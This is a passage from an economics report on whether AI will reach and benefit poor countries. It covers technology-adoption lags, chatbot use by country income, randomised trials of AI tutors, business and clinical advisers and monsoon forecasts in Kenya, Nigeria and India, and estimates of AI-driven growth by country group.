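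Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries, from spinning machines to the internet. When they plotted the use of a technology against time, the curves had roughly the same shape everywhere, steep at first and then flatter. If telephones came late to a country, its curve lies further to the right. If people there use telephones less, it lies lower down. In simplified form, the curve is

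ln(use) = a + b × t + c × ln(t − τ − D),

where t is the year, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. The term a captures intensity of use, meaning how heavily the country uses the technology once its income and its late start are taken into account. The terms b and c are the same for every country.

Under this formula, use grows each year at the rate b + c/(t − τ − D), so growth slows toward its long-run rate, b, in the years after the technology arrives. If c is 1, annual growth is 20 percentage points above b five years after arrival, but only 5 points above it after twenty years. Researchers can therefore use how quickly growth is slowing to infer when the technology arrived.

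The method works only when the data include the early, curved part of the path. Comin and Mestieri had data for 1,841 combinations of country and technology, and kept the 65 per cent that gave plausible and precise estimates. The average lag, counted from the year of invention, was 42 years. Because it starts at invention and the average includes rich countries, it doesn't measure how many years poor countries are behind rich ones.

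### Shorter delays, wider gaps in use

Comin and Mestieri then fitted trends to their estimates by year of invention, separately for 17 rich countries and for the rest of the world. They call the rich group Western, although it includes Japan. The table shows what those trends imply.

| Year of invention | Lag in Western countries | Lag elsewhere | Difference | Intensity of use elsewhere (Western = 100%) |
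|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 42 years | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 14 years | 37% |
| 1983 | 11 years | 14 years | 3 years | 24% |

Individual technologies vary a lot around these trends. The internet, which Comin and Mestieri date to 1983, took only six years to reach the average country in their sample. The gap in use still widens when they assume that demand for technology rises faster than income, so it isn't just a result of poor countries having less to spend.

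Light use costs a country far more than a short delay. In their model, the long-run ratio of Western income to income elsewhere is

income ratio = exp(g × d) × (1/I)^(1/0.7),

where g is growth at the frontier, d is the difference in lags and I is relative intensity of use. With growth of 2 per cent a year and the figures for 1983, the three-year delay makes Western countries about 7 per cent richer. The gap in use would eventually make them about 7.5 times richer if it applied to every technology. Latham-Proença's model of late automation allows for lighter use only by adding a few years to the delay, which may be its most optimistic assumption.

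Average income in Western countries rose from 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri's model, using their estimated trends in technology adoption, reproduced about three-quarters of this widening. In the nineteenth century, the later arrival of new technologies outside the West accounted for half of the widening. In the twentieth, the differences in arrival times shrank, but incomes kept diverging because the rest of the world used the technologies less intensively. If its intensity of use relative to the West had stayed at the pre-industrial level, the income ratio in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

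Comin and Mestieri did not try to explain why poor countries used technology less. Besides weak schools and scarce credit, Acemoglu and colleagues point to poor management and technologies designed for other conditions. Some of these also lower incomes directly, so technology may not be the underlying cause of the whole three-quarters. Small practical obstacles matter too. In one experiment that Acemoglu and colleagues review, farmers in western Kenya passed up fertiliser that would have paid for itself, but bought it when sellers offered free delivery just after the harvest.

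Older research seems to contradict this. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that differences between countries in the use of a typical technology shrink by about 4 per cent a year, which would halve them in 17 years. The differences shrink three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. Both findings can be true, because late starters gradually catch up in their use of a technology such as the telephone, while the gap that remains in the long run is larger for newer technologies than for older ones.

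The evidence that digital technology has closed the gap in use is weak. A recent update, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, covers 31 technologies and finds an average lag of 41 years, ranging from 117 years for spinning machines to two years for 4G mobile networks. It also finds that the gap in use has begun to narrow for technologies invented after 1990. But its data include only three of those, the 2G, 3G and 4G networks, and it measures each by how many people live within range of a signal, so someone near a 4G mast counts in full even without a phone. The average country in the sample still used personal computers, mobile phones and the internet only 43 to 50 per cent as intensively as rich countries.

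### What the 80, 40 and 20 years measure

According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40, and computers and the internet 20. The report contrasts these delays with the spread of ChatGPT, which drew half of its traffic from middle-income countries within six months of its launch.

The Bank does not define arrival consistently in its figures of 80, 40 and 20 years. In one passage they are the time a technology took to "reach" lower-income countries. In another they run from first use in high-income countries to wide use in lower-income ones, but the Bank does not define wide use. It credits the figures to Comin and Mestieri and to a 2020 essay by Gill, but Comin and Mestieri's own averages are 110 years for steam and motor ships, 47 for electricity, 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet.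 Those averages are counted from invention and cover both rich and poor countries. The Bank's figures give a fair picture of shrinking delays, but they are too imprecise to measure AI against.

In a stricter comparison, the Bank counts a technology as having arrived once 3 per cent of the population uses it. By that definition, the internet reached low- and middle-income countries six years after high-income ones, and ChatGPT reached them after five months.

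The five-month figure describes middle-income countries better than the poorest ones. In April 2025, only 0.7 per cent of internet users in low-income countries used ChatGPT, and most people there were not online at all. Rich countries had passed the 3 per cent mark over two years earlier, so by this measure the delay for the poorest countries was at least two years and had not ended.

### Mobile money in Kenya and electricity in Africa

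M-Pesa, a Kenyan service for sending money by phone, shows how fast a technology can spread among poor people. Safaricom, the country's largest phone company, launched it in 2007, and about 70 per cent of Kenyan households were using it within four years. A customer gives cash to a local shopkeeper, who credits the customer's phone, and the customer can then send the money by text message. The economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack compared areas where the number of these shopkeepers had grown quickly with areas where it had grown slowly. They estimated in 2016 that mobile money had lifted about 2 per cent of Kenyan households out of extreme poverty.

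M-Pesa spread quickly in Kenya because most of what it needed was already there. It ran on basic phones that many people owned or could borrow, and it used existing shops. Few Kenyans had bank accounts, and many city workers were sending cash home by bus or with friends. Most people with a phone were Safaricom customers, so sender and receiver were usually on the same network. M-Pesa failed in South Africa, where far more people had bank accounts. Vodacom launched it there in 2010 and closed it in 2016 because too few people used it.

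Electricity arrived in Africa early and then spread slowly. Kimberley, a South African mining town, had electric street lights in 1882, the year Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York. More than 140 years later, close to 600 million people in Sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity at home. Outside South Africa, the average person in the region uses less than 200 kilowatt-hours a year, less than many refrigerators.

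A phone company can cover a whole district from a few masts and sell airtime in tiny amounts, whereas an electricity company has to run a wire to every house, and the household then has to buy something to plug in. AI advice can use the same phones and networks as M-Pesa, but electricity is the closer comparison for AI that runs machinery.

### Who uses chatbots

The most detailed figures by income group cover ChatGPT in the spring of 2025. The first column of figures comes from the World Bank, and the second from *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026).

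| Country group | Internet users who use ChatGPT, April 2025 | Visits per internet user, May 2025 (high-income = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| High-income | almost 25% | 100 |
| Upper-middle-income | 5.8% | about 33 |
| Lower-middle-income | 4.7% | about 13 |
| Low-income | 0.7% | about 2 |

Internet users in high-income countries were about 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as those in low-income countries, and made about 50 times as many visits. Most of the difference in visits therefore came from the share of internet users who used ChatGPT, rather than how often each user visited.

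Both columns leave out people who are offline. Only about a quarter of people in low-income countries use the internet, so roughly one in 600 of all people there was using ChatGPT, compared with almost one in four in high-income countries.

These figures come from website traffic, so a person with two devices can count twice, which probably inflates the numbers for rich countries. People who reach an AI model through a voice call or a messaging app don't appear as visitors to ChatGPT's website. The figures for upper-middle-income countries understate overall AI use because that group includes China, where ChatGPT has little presence and people use other chatbots. The figures are also more than a year old, and AI has become cheaper since then.

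Microsoft estimates the use of all AI tools from data on its own devices and services, and adjusts for countries where people mostly use phones. According to Mahler and colleagues, these estimates put use below 10 per cent of working-age people in most of Sub-Saharan Africa, a share that could still be much higher than the ChatGPT figures suggest. The estimates are least certain for the poorest countries, because the adjustments matter most where few people own computers.

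Microsoft's January 2026 report found that AI use in the "Global North", broadly the rich countries, rose from 22.9 per cent of working-age people in the first half of 2025 to 24.7 per cent in the second. In the "Global South" it rose from 13.1 to 14.1 per cent. The gap grew in percentage points, which Microsoft described as a widening divide, but use rose by about 8 per cent in both groups, so the ratio between them stayed at 1.75. The Global South includes China, India and Brazil, so its average shows little about low-income countries.

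Anthropic's Economic Index uses conversations with Claude, its AI model, to compare each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age population. Dividing the first by the second gives scores in poorer countries that are about a tenth of those in high-income countries. In the September 2025 edition, a country with 1 per cent higher income per person had about 0.7 per cent more use per person. At that rate, a country with a tenth of another's income per person would have about a fifth of its use per person. Claude is popular with programmers and Anthropic does not offer it everywhere, so the index may overstate the gap in everyday use of AI.

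The World Bank's more encouraging numbers are totals that aren't adjusted for population. More than half of the people who used ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek or Gemini in 2025 lived in developing countries, but those countries have more than four-fifths of the world's people. If users were split evenly between rich and developing countries, a person in a rich country would be nearly five times as likely to use one of these chatbots as a person in a developing country.

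### From asking a chatbot to running a business

Surveys suggest that Kenyan and Nigerian firms may have caught up with American firms in using AI. Fewer than 5 per cent of Kenyan and Nigerian firms used it in 2022. By 2025 about 40 per cent did, the same share as in the United States, according to the World Bank's survey of seven countries.

But the survey covers only registered firms with at least five workers, and none of the seven countries is low-income. It therefore misses the farms and household businesses where most of the extreme poor earn their living. The Bank asked firms when they had first used any AI technology, so a hotel whose manager once used AI to translate an email counts the same as a lender that uses it to assess every loan.

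The Bank's economists found that the gaps in AI use between rich and poor countries, and between larger and smaller firms, were wider for complex uses than for simple ones. Poor countries have fewer jobs that suit AI, which explains part of the gap between countries but not all of it. The economists describe the pattern as "rapid diffusion, shallow adoption, slower transformation".

Factory owners had to redesign their buildings before they got the full benefit of electric power, and businesses spent years reorganising around computers. Rich countries have to reorganise for AI too, so low use of AI in poor countries today does not prove that they will stay behind. But poor countries have fewer managers and engineers to do the reorganising.

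A tool can also fail because its makers designed it for other conditions. The World Bank describes an AI system that checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. When clinics adopted it, it rejected more than a fifth of the nurses' photographs because the lighting differed from that in its training images, so it did not help those patients.

Within poor countries, AI use is concentrated among people who already have an advantage. Mahler and colleagues report that computing professionals and teachers account for nearly three-quarters of AI use in middle-income countries, while use in high-income countries is spread over many more occupations. People with higher education and people in cities are also more likely to have jobs that AI could assist, and few of the extreme poor have such jobs.

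### Phones, data, skills and language

In low-income countries, 5 gigabytes of mobile data costs more than 15 per cent of the average person's total budget. Food takes about 60 per cent, and the data would use up nearly half of what remains. Typed questions need very little data, so a careful user could spend far less. Pictures, video and running a business online would need much more.

Governments can raise or lower the price of phones through taxes. Kenya removed its 16 per cent value added tax on mobile handsets in 2009. Deloitte and GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, estimated that this tripled purchases and raised internet use by more than 50 per cent. The true effect may be smaller, because GSMA campaigns against such taxes and more Kenyans were buying phones each year anyway. Björkegren, who studied the spread of mobile phones in Rwanda, estimated that handset taxes cost people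 more than three times what they raise, partly because a phone is more useful when more of its owner's friends have one.

Even a basic phone is harder to charge for people without electricity at home. More than two-thirds of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa lack a reliable internet connection, which limits what AI tutors can do there. The United States has 20,000 times as many servers per person as low-income countries, but this gap is less of an obstacle, because a farmer in Malawi can use a model that runs in Europe.

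Fewer than 5 per cent of people in low-income countries used basic digital services such as email and web search in 2023. Speaking to an AI model takes less skill than using these services, but only if the model works in the speaker's language. English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses and an even larger share of the best text for training AI. Models are often less accurate in languages spoken mainly in poor countries, so the people who would gain most from spoken advice may get the least accurate answers.

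Countries with faster internet, better access to electricity, more schooling and stronger institutions use chatbots more than other countries at the same income level. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that cheaper AI alone would not close the gap. In the firm survey, the main reasons for not using AI were a lack of information and money.

### Whether AI breaks the old pattern

AI has reached middle-income countries faster than any earlier general technology in these records. The evidence for low-income countries is weaker. Some people in nearly all of them can use a chatbot, so the lag before first use was very short there too. But common use is already taking longer than the five months in the Bank's comparison, and nobody yet knows how much longer it will take.

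None of the evidence shows a smaller gap in intensity of use. Use per person is much lower in poorer countries, and Microsoft's figures show no sign of catching up during 2025. But it is too early to conclude that the gap will last. Comin and Mestieri's method cannot distinguish late arrival from permanently light use until growth in use begins to slow. AI use is still growing fast almost everywhere, so a country with few users in 2025 could be a year or two behind or remain a light user for decades.

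Economists have measured gaps in the adoption of older technologies in years. Vietnam in 1994 had as many personal computers per person as the United States had in 1980, so it was 14 years behind. Repeating this calculation for AI each year would show whether low-income countries were closing the gap or falling further behind.

Measuring how much people in poor countries use AI would need better data than anyone now publishes. Household surveys in these countries would have to ask about AI every year, including voice services and advice that someone else looked up for the respondent. AI companies could help measure use in production by publishing how much text their models process for business customers in each country and industry. Surveys of small farms and unregistered businesses could record which tasks people use AI for and how often. If use in those workplaces rose faster than in similar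 workplaces in rich countries, AI would be narrowing a gap that most earlier technologies widened.

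## What AI tools have done for poor people in trials

Even if AI spreads quickly, it will help poor people only if it supplies something they lack. Optimists think poor people lack expertise and that AI can supply it. Researchers can test this by giving an AI adviser, tutor or forecast to people chosen at random and comparing them with people who did not get it. If a lack of expertise was holding the first group back, they should earn higher profits, be healthier or learn more.

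In trials so far, AI tools have raised pupils' test scores and improved clinicians' notes, but there is little evidence that they have raised incomes. Few of the people in these trials were probably extremely poor.

### A business adviser in Kenya

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) describe a five-month trial with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. They gave a random group an adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. That group asked it questions over WhatsApp, while the others received a standard business guide, according to ICTworks (2024), a website about technology in developing countries.

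On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue or profit. But in the journal version, businesses that were already struggling did nearly 10 per cent worse with the adviser, while stronger ones may have done over 15 per cent better. The evidence for a gap between the two groups is stronger than the evidence for either figure.

Suppose a struggling shopkeeper earns $2 a day and a successful one $4. With effects of this size, they would earn $1.80 and $4.60. Their average income would rise by 7 per cent even though the poorer one earned less.

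Otis and colleagues found that strong and weak entrepreneurs asked similar questions and got similar advice, but differed in which suggestions they chose and how they carried them out. The weaker owners may have lacked the judgement to tell good ideas from bad. A newer model might offer fewer bad ideas, so the losses may not recur.

The participants already ran businesses and could use WhatsApp, which probably excluded most of the extreme poor. In Sub-Saharan Africa, a basic device with internet access costs the poorest fifth about 99 per cent of a month's income, according to the development blog Under Development.

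### Tutoring in Nigerian schools

AI tutoring has produced the clearest gains, in learning rather than income. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues ran a trial in nine public secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria (*From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, 2025). Pupils aged about 15 volunteered for an after-school English programme, and a lottery decided who got a place. Those selected could attend twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks, working in pairs with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. Teachers kept the pupils on task and supplied the opening prompts, which told the chatbot to act as a tutor instead of just giving answers.

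Pupils who won a place scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than those who did not. The typical education trial in poorer countries raises reading scores by 0.14 standard deviations. The pupils also did better in their end-of-year English exam, which covered much more than the sessions had. De Simone and colleagues equate the gain to about a year and a half of normal schooling. That estimate is so large partly because pupils in Nigeria learn little in a normal year.

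Only about 64 per cent of the lottery winners and 50 per cent of the other pupils took the final test, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable. The effect stayed positive when the researchers adjusted for this. But excluding the largest school halved the effect on the whole test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, and the remaining effect was only weakly significant.

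The trial also cannot separate the chatbot's effect from that of extra study time, because the other pupils got no extra lessons. De Simone and colleagues doubt that extra time alone explains the result, since human tutoring does little in large groups. They also cite a trial in Ghana, where pupils who used an AI maths tutor by phone for an hour a week improved by 0.36 standard deviations. In Türkiye, by contrast, AI could harm learning when pupils relied on it too heavily.

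Nobody has yet measured whether the Nigerian pupils earn more. De Simone and colleagues project that their wages will be 14 per cent higher, but they use Kenyan data on how test scores affect pay and assume that the gains last. Most of the pupils were probably not among the poorest Nigerians, since they lived in a city, had reached senior secondary school and attended schools with computer labs.

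### Clinical advice in Kenya and Nigeria

Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses an AI tool that reads clinicians' notes during a visit and warns them of possible mistakes. Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and often work without a doctor to consult. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits to clinicians who had the tool with visits to clinicians who did not, 39,849 visits in all. Physicians who reviewed the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in the AI group. But about 4 per cent of patients in each group later said they were not feeling better. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which made the model the tool uses.

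Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested the tool in a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed more advanced care or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other group. The two groups were unevenly spread across clinics and clinicians. After the researchers adjusted for this, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI. That difference could still be due to chance, since the likely range runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

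The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. A co-author told NPR in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that detecting a smaller benefit would take about 139,000 people.

As in the business trial, users often did not follow good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged 92 per cent safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only a fifth of cases, and the experts thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow it was unjustified in 72 per cent of cases. The clinics also had less room to improve than most. Korom and colleagues report that an earlier system of simple computerised rules, along with other reforms, had raised compliance with national guidelines from 40 to over 90 per cent within a year.

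A trial at two Nigerian clinics suggests that better notes can be misleading. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports that health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of patients after AI feedback. Academic physicians who later read the notes preferred the AI-assisted plans, but physicians at the clinics saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. Laboratory tests also showed no significant increase in the detection of the conditions tested for. The fall in errors that reviewers found in Kenya may therefore partly reflect better record-keeping.

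Neither Kenyan study reports patients' incomes. Patients in the randomised trial spent nearly $4 each on antibiotics alone, more than someone at the extreme poverty line lives on in a day, so probably few of them were that poor. Such studies are also rare. The World Bank found that only 0.2 per cent of articles on AI in health care measure the effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

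### Monsoon forecasts in India

Farmers who depend on rain want to plant just after the monsoon begins, to get a longer growing season. But if they plant before the rain has settled in, a dry spell can kill the seeds. In 2025 the Indian government sent AI forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to the phones of about 38 million farmers, up to four weeks ahead. The rains reached southern India early that year but then stalled on their way north. According to the Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025), the forecasts predicted the pause, and farmers had no other warning of it. The commission's staff work at the University of Chicago laboratory that helped the government with the programme, so this assessment is not independent.

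An accurate forecast can raise living standards. In the Indian state of Telangana, Burlig and co-authors gave randomly chosen farmers a forecast of when the monsoon would begin, issued about 40 days ahead by a research institute in Potsdam. J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, reports that the forecast would have been right in about 73 per cent of the past fifty years. Farmers who learned that the season would be longer than they had expected spent 34 per cent more on preparing their crops, while those who got bad news spent less. Food consumption rose by 7 per cent. This is the clearest gain in living standards in any of these trials, but the trial tested the value of a good forecast, whether or not AI produced it.

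The effect of the 2025 forecasts is harder to establish. In the state of Odisha, farmers in some areas received both text messages and recorded calls, while those in other areas received only texts. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes a survey of 2,058 farmers that compares the two groups. Because both groups got the forecast by text, the survey can measure the effect of adding calls but not the effect of the forecast itself.

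Most of the 38 million were probably above the extreme poverty line, since few Indians are still below it. The farmers who got the texts had registered for a scheme that pays landowners, so landless labourers, who are often poorer, would have had to hear the forecast from someone else.

### Farm advice by phone

A government farm adviser in Nigeria may serve 5,000 to 10,000 farmers, and India has about one adviser for every 5,000, according to the World Bank. Phone services could reach many more farmers. Virtual Agronomist, an AI service in seven African countries, covered 200,000 farm plots within a year of its launch, and its users' yields were 1.4 to 1.9 times those of neighbours who did not use it.

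These figures almost certainly overstate the effect because farmers chose whether to use the service. The World Bank warns that those who did may have been more skilled or had more money for fertiliser. It also reports that wheat yields rose by 38 per cent when over 50,000 small farmers in Ethiopia received fertiliser advice for their own plots instead of general recommendations. These African services probably come closest to reaching the extreme poor, but the evidence for them is weaker than for services in richer places.

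Better evidence comes from a voice-call service in Odisha that combines weather information with farm advice. It is simpler than a chatbot that answers a farmer's own questions. The Innovation Commission reports that Cole and co-authors found the service raised profits by $4.50 to $13 per farmer on average, and by $30 to $47 where there had been too much rain. Advice seems to be worth most when conditions are unusual.

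For a very poor family, the average gain of $13 is small. A household of six at the extreme poverty line consumes about $8,100 worth of goods a year at American prices. Even if a dollar buys four times as much in Odisha as in the United States, the gain is worth $52 at American prices, or 0.6 per cent of that household's annual consumption.

### When expertise is not the shortage

As Björkegren argued about farming, poor people's main problems may lie elsewhere. In the strictest version of this argument, a farmer's harvest is

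harvest = min(K, F, W),

where K is the harvest that the farmer's knowledge would allow, F the harvest that the available fertiliser would allow, and W the harvest that the available water would allow. Suppose these are 2, 1 and 3 tonnes. The farmer harvests 1 tonne, and advice that doubles K to 4 adds nothing. Doubling the fertiliser would double the harvest, but at that point knowledge would become a limit too.

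Evidence from farm advice programmes partly supports this argument. A review of randomised trials, described in Under Development, found that these programmes often taught farmers more and got them to adopt new methods, but had inconsistent effects on yields and profits. Farmers often couldn't borrow money for fertiliser and seed, or had nowhere to sell a larger harvest. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) adds that farmers may distrust AI advice or be unable to risk following it, just as with advice from people.

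AI can help a midwife spot a dangerous pregnancy on an ultrasound scan, but the mother may still need access to a surgeon, blood and electricity. About 90 per cent of women with breast cancer survive five years in the United States, compared with 40 per cent in South Africa. Earlier detection would do little to close that gap where drugs and radiotherapy machines are scarce.

AI tools can also lack the expertise they are meant to supply. Under Development describes a tuberculosis model that had worked elsewhere but flagged only about a quarter of the abnormal chest X-rays in a South African study. The developers of a skin-disease app had reported about 70 per cent accuracy, mostly on light skin. When researchers tried it on dark skin in Uganda, its top five suggestions included the correct diagnosis only 17 per cent of the time. It never identified fungal infections, the most common problem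 in the sample. Such failures can be avoided, at least in some settings. Penda's tool used a general model with Kenyan guidelines in its instructions, and most of its serious warnings were sound.

The strict version of the argument, in which inputs cannot make up for one another at all, goes too far. Farmers in Telangana found the money to invest more once they knew the season would be long, so a lack of information had been limiting their investment. The Nigerian pupils learned more despite power cuts and unreliable internet. The argument is stronger for treatments that need drugs or surgery, and for farmers who already know what to buy but can't afford it.

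*Under Development* argues that several of the things a technology needs are usually missing at once, so an investor who supplies only one of them earns little. This challenges some people's expectation that a sufficiently useful technology will attract investment in whatever else it needs. Electricity's slow spread in Africa supports the paper's argument.

### Cheap tools with small gains

AI tools don't have to remove every obstacle to be worthwhile, because some of them cost very little.

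| Tool | Cost per person | People who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Monsoon forecasts, India | 2.7 cents for the 2025 season | About 38 million farmers |
| Clinic assistant, Kenya | 4 cents per patient for running the AI model | About 4,700 patients in the randomised trial |
| Voice calls with farm advice, Odisha | Under 20 cents a year | About 5 million farmers |
| AI tutoring, Nigeria | $48 for six weeks, or $9 for each additional pupil | 657 pupils offered a place |

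The monsoon forecasts cost about $1 million. Raising the average farmer's income by 3 cents would more than cover that cost. The Odisha service returned at least $22 in profit for each dollar spent. In Kenya, the central estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients. If that is right, the AI model cost about $8 per failure prevented, not counting computers and staff.

Another reason for governments and donors to pay for forecasts is that farmers share them. A farmer who buys a forecast can pass it on to the whole village, so few people would pay what it is worth to them. Sharing also means that a free service can help farmers who don't receive it directly. In Pakistan, farmers adjusted their work to forecasts that only their neighbours had received.

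A tool can be very cost-effective and still leave people poor. Rethink Priorities compares AI with mobile money in East Africa, which reduced poverty and helped families cope with shocks but did much less to raise productivity across the economy. But growth incidence curves miss some of the benefits of these tools, because a child who survives an infection or learns to read better is better off even if the family's income stays the same.

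### Who gained within the trials

In both trials where people asked a chatbot questions themselves, those who were already doing better benefited more. In the Kenyan business trial, the weaker owners ended up worse off. In Nigeria, pupils at every level gained, but stronger pupils and those from better-off homes gained more. Many of the poorer pupils had hardly used a computer before. Girls gained more than boys, though much of that difference may come from one girls' school with low initial scores.

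A forecast is easier to use, because everyone gets the same short message and nobody has to think of the right question. This may help spread the gains widely, but the Indian studies do not directly compare richer and poorer farmers. In the Kenyan clinics, the effect did not differ clearly by patients' age or condition, and the researchers did not compare patients by income.

Small trials can also mislead us about what would happen if everyone used the same tool. If one farmer harvests 10 per cent more, the price of grain doesn't change, and the farmer earns 10 per cent more from selling it. If every farmer in a region harvests 10 per cent more and the price falls by 10 per cent, they earn 1 per cent less than before (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99). As with the Green Revolution's seeds, the gain then goes to families who buy grain. Similarly, a shop that uses AI to attract customers may take them from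 a shop outside the trial, whose losses nobody counts.

Trials can also underestimate the benefits. Some Nigerian pupils who lost the lottery got into the sessions anyway, which made the programme look less effective than it was. Most of the trials were short, and the chatbot trials in Kenya and Nigeria used GPT-4 or its successor GPT-4o, which newer models have far surpassed. To measure the effect on a whole local economy, researchers would have to give a tool to entire districts chosen at random and track prices and wages there for several years, including the wages of people who never used it.

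## How much AI growth abroad would reach poor countries through trade, capital and transfers

A farmer in Malawi could gain from AI without using it. If AI makes rich countries richer, they may buy more of what Malawi grows, and Malawi's imports may become cheaper. Relatives abroad may send more money home, and foreign governments may give more aid. The size of these gains depends first on how fast rich countries grow.

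### How fast rich countries might grow

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year a reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, though they don't call this a forecast. They think growth above 10 per cent is extremely unlikely in that time. Growth of 4.7 per cent a year would double income in 15 years, whereas the current American rate of about 2 per cent would raise it by about a third.

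Moll and Imas expect AI's abilities to keep growing fast and accept that double-digit growth is possible in theory. But they argue that such growth would require five things at once: automation spreading quickly through the whole economy, people continuing to spend heavily on whatever machines produce, firms having buyers for the extra output and reasons to invest, AI speeding up research enormously, and no cyber incidents that destroy much of the gain. The spending condition matters most for poor countries, because they sell some of the things machines can't make more of, such as minerals or land. If people spend their new income on those things, they become more valuable.

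*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, works out how three paths for AI would affect the American economy by 2030. It doesn't assign probabilities to the scenarios. The shares of tasks in the table come from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

| Scenario | Share of tasks AI performs in 2030 | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | Unemployment in 2030 |
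|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% higher | Almost unchanged |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% higher | 4.6% |
| Extreme | Nearly a third | 32% higher | Nearly 12% |

In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 per cent a year by 2030, and workers' share of national income falls from 60 to 45 per cent. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what they expected from AI. When they put the median answers into the model, the results were close to the substantial scenario. All three scenarios leave out rapid advances in robots, so they cover the automation of office work but not of construction or farming.

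The range matters for poor countries because, in the model of late automation that Coefficient Giving published, the same delay in adopting AI costs a poor country far more of its income when growth abroad speeds up more.

### Estimates by group of countries

Most estimates of AI's effect on growth cover only the United States and other rich economies. The working paper *Will AI Growth Reach the Developing World?* (Björkegren, Lagakos and VanVuren, 2026) appeared only in November 2026. Several other studies from 2025 and 2026 compare groups of countries.

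Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, start from experiments with individual workers. For each industry in each country, they calculate

productivity gain = gain per task × share of tasks exposed to AI × rise in AI adoption by firms.

The study sets the gain per task at 30 per cent, and in its central case AI spreads about as fast as computers and the internet did. It then puts the results into a model of world trade, in which AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in real income per person over the next ten years, depending on the country. The results cover members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and the G20 group of large economies. Even among these, the richer countries tend to gain more.

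The same multiplication shows how low-income countries could gain much less. IMF researchers estimate that AI could affect about 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies and 26 per cent in low-income countries. If, as a rough exercise, we treat those figures as the shares of tasks exposed and assume that adoption rises by 40 percentage points in both groups, the gain over ten years is 7.2 per cent in advanced economies and 3.1 per cent in low-income countries. If adoption in low-income countries rises by only 10 points, their gain falls to 0.8 per cent.

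Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, look for an effect that has already happened. They compare the growth of 16 industries in 56 economies between 2022 and 2023. Leaving out a control for each industry's size, their equation is

industry growth = β × (country's preparedness × industry's exposure) + country effect + industry effect.

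Industries highly exposed to AI, such as finance, outgrew less exposed ones, such as construction, by more in countries that were better prepared for AI, as we would expect if AI is raising growth. Preparedness is an IMF score for digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Each additional standard deviation of preparedness was associated with a growth gap between highly exposed and barely exposed industries that was about two percentage points wider. Gambacorta and colleagues calculate from this that the short-run boost from AI was about a third smaller in emerging economies than in advanced ones.

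This estimate deserves the least weight. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so few firms could have reorganised around it by 2023. Finance may have done well in well-prepared countries for other reasons. The "emerging" group also includes countries as different as Nepal and Singapore, so its average is a poor guide to Malawi.

Eugenio Cerutti and co-authors at the IMF model the world economy, allowing for differences in countries' exposure to AI, preparedness for it and access to it. According to a summary by Gambacorta and colleagues, the model shows that AI could raise growth more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *AI and the global productivity divide*, written for the OECD, and stress that poor countries have little of the finance, software and professional work where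 most of the gains occur.

The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) starts from a baseline of 0.8 per cent annual productivity growth and adds 0.6, 1 or about 1.9 percentage points a year from 2026 to 2039. The largest boost would repeat the fastest ten years of productivity growth on record.

| Study | Method | Countries and period | Result by income group |
|---|---|---|---|
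| Filippucci and colleagues | Trade model with many industries | OECD and G20, next ten years | 0.1 to 0.95 points a year, generally more in richer countries |
| Gambacorta and colleagues | Statistical comparison of industries | 56 economies, 2022–23 | Boost about a third smaller in emerging economies |
| Cerutti and co-authors | Model of the world economy | All income groups | Boost more than twice as large in advanced as in low-income countries |
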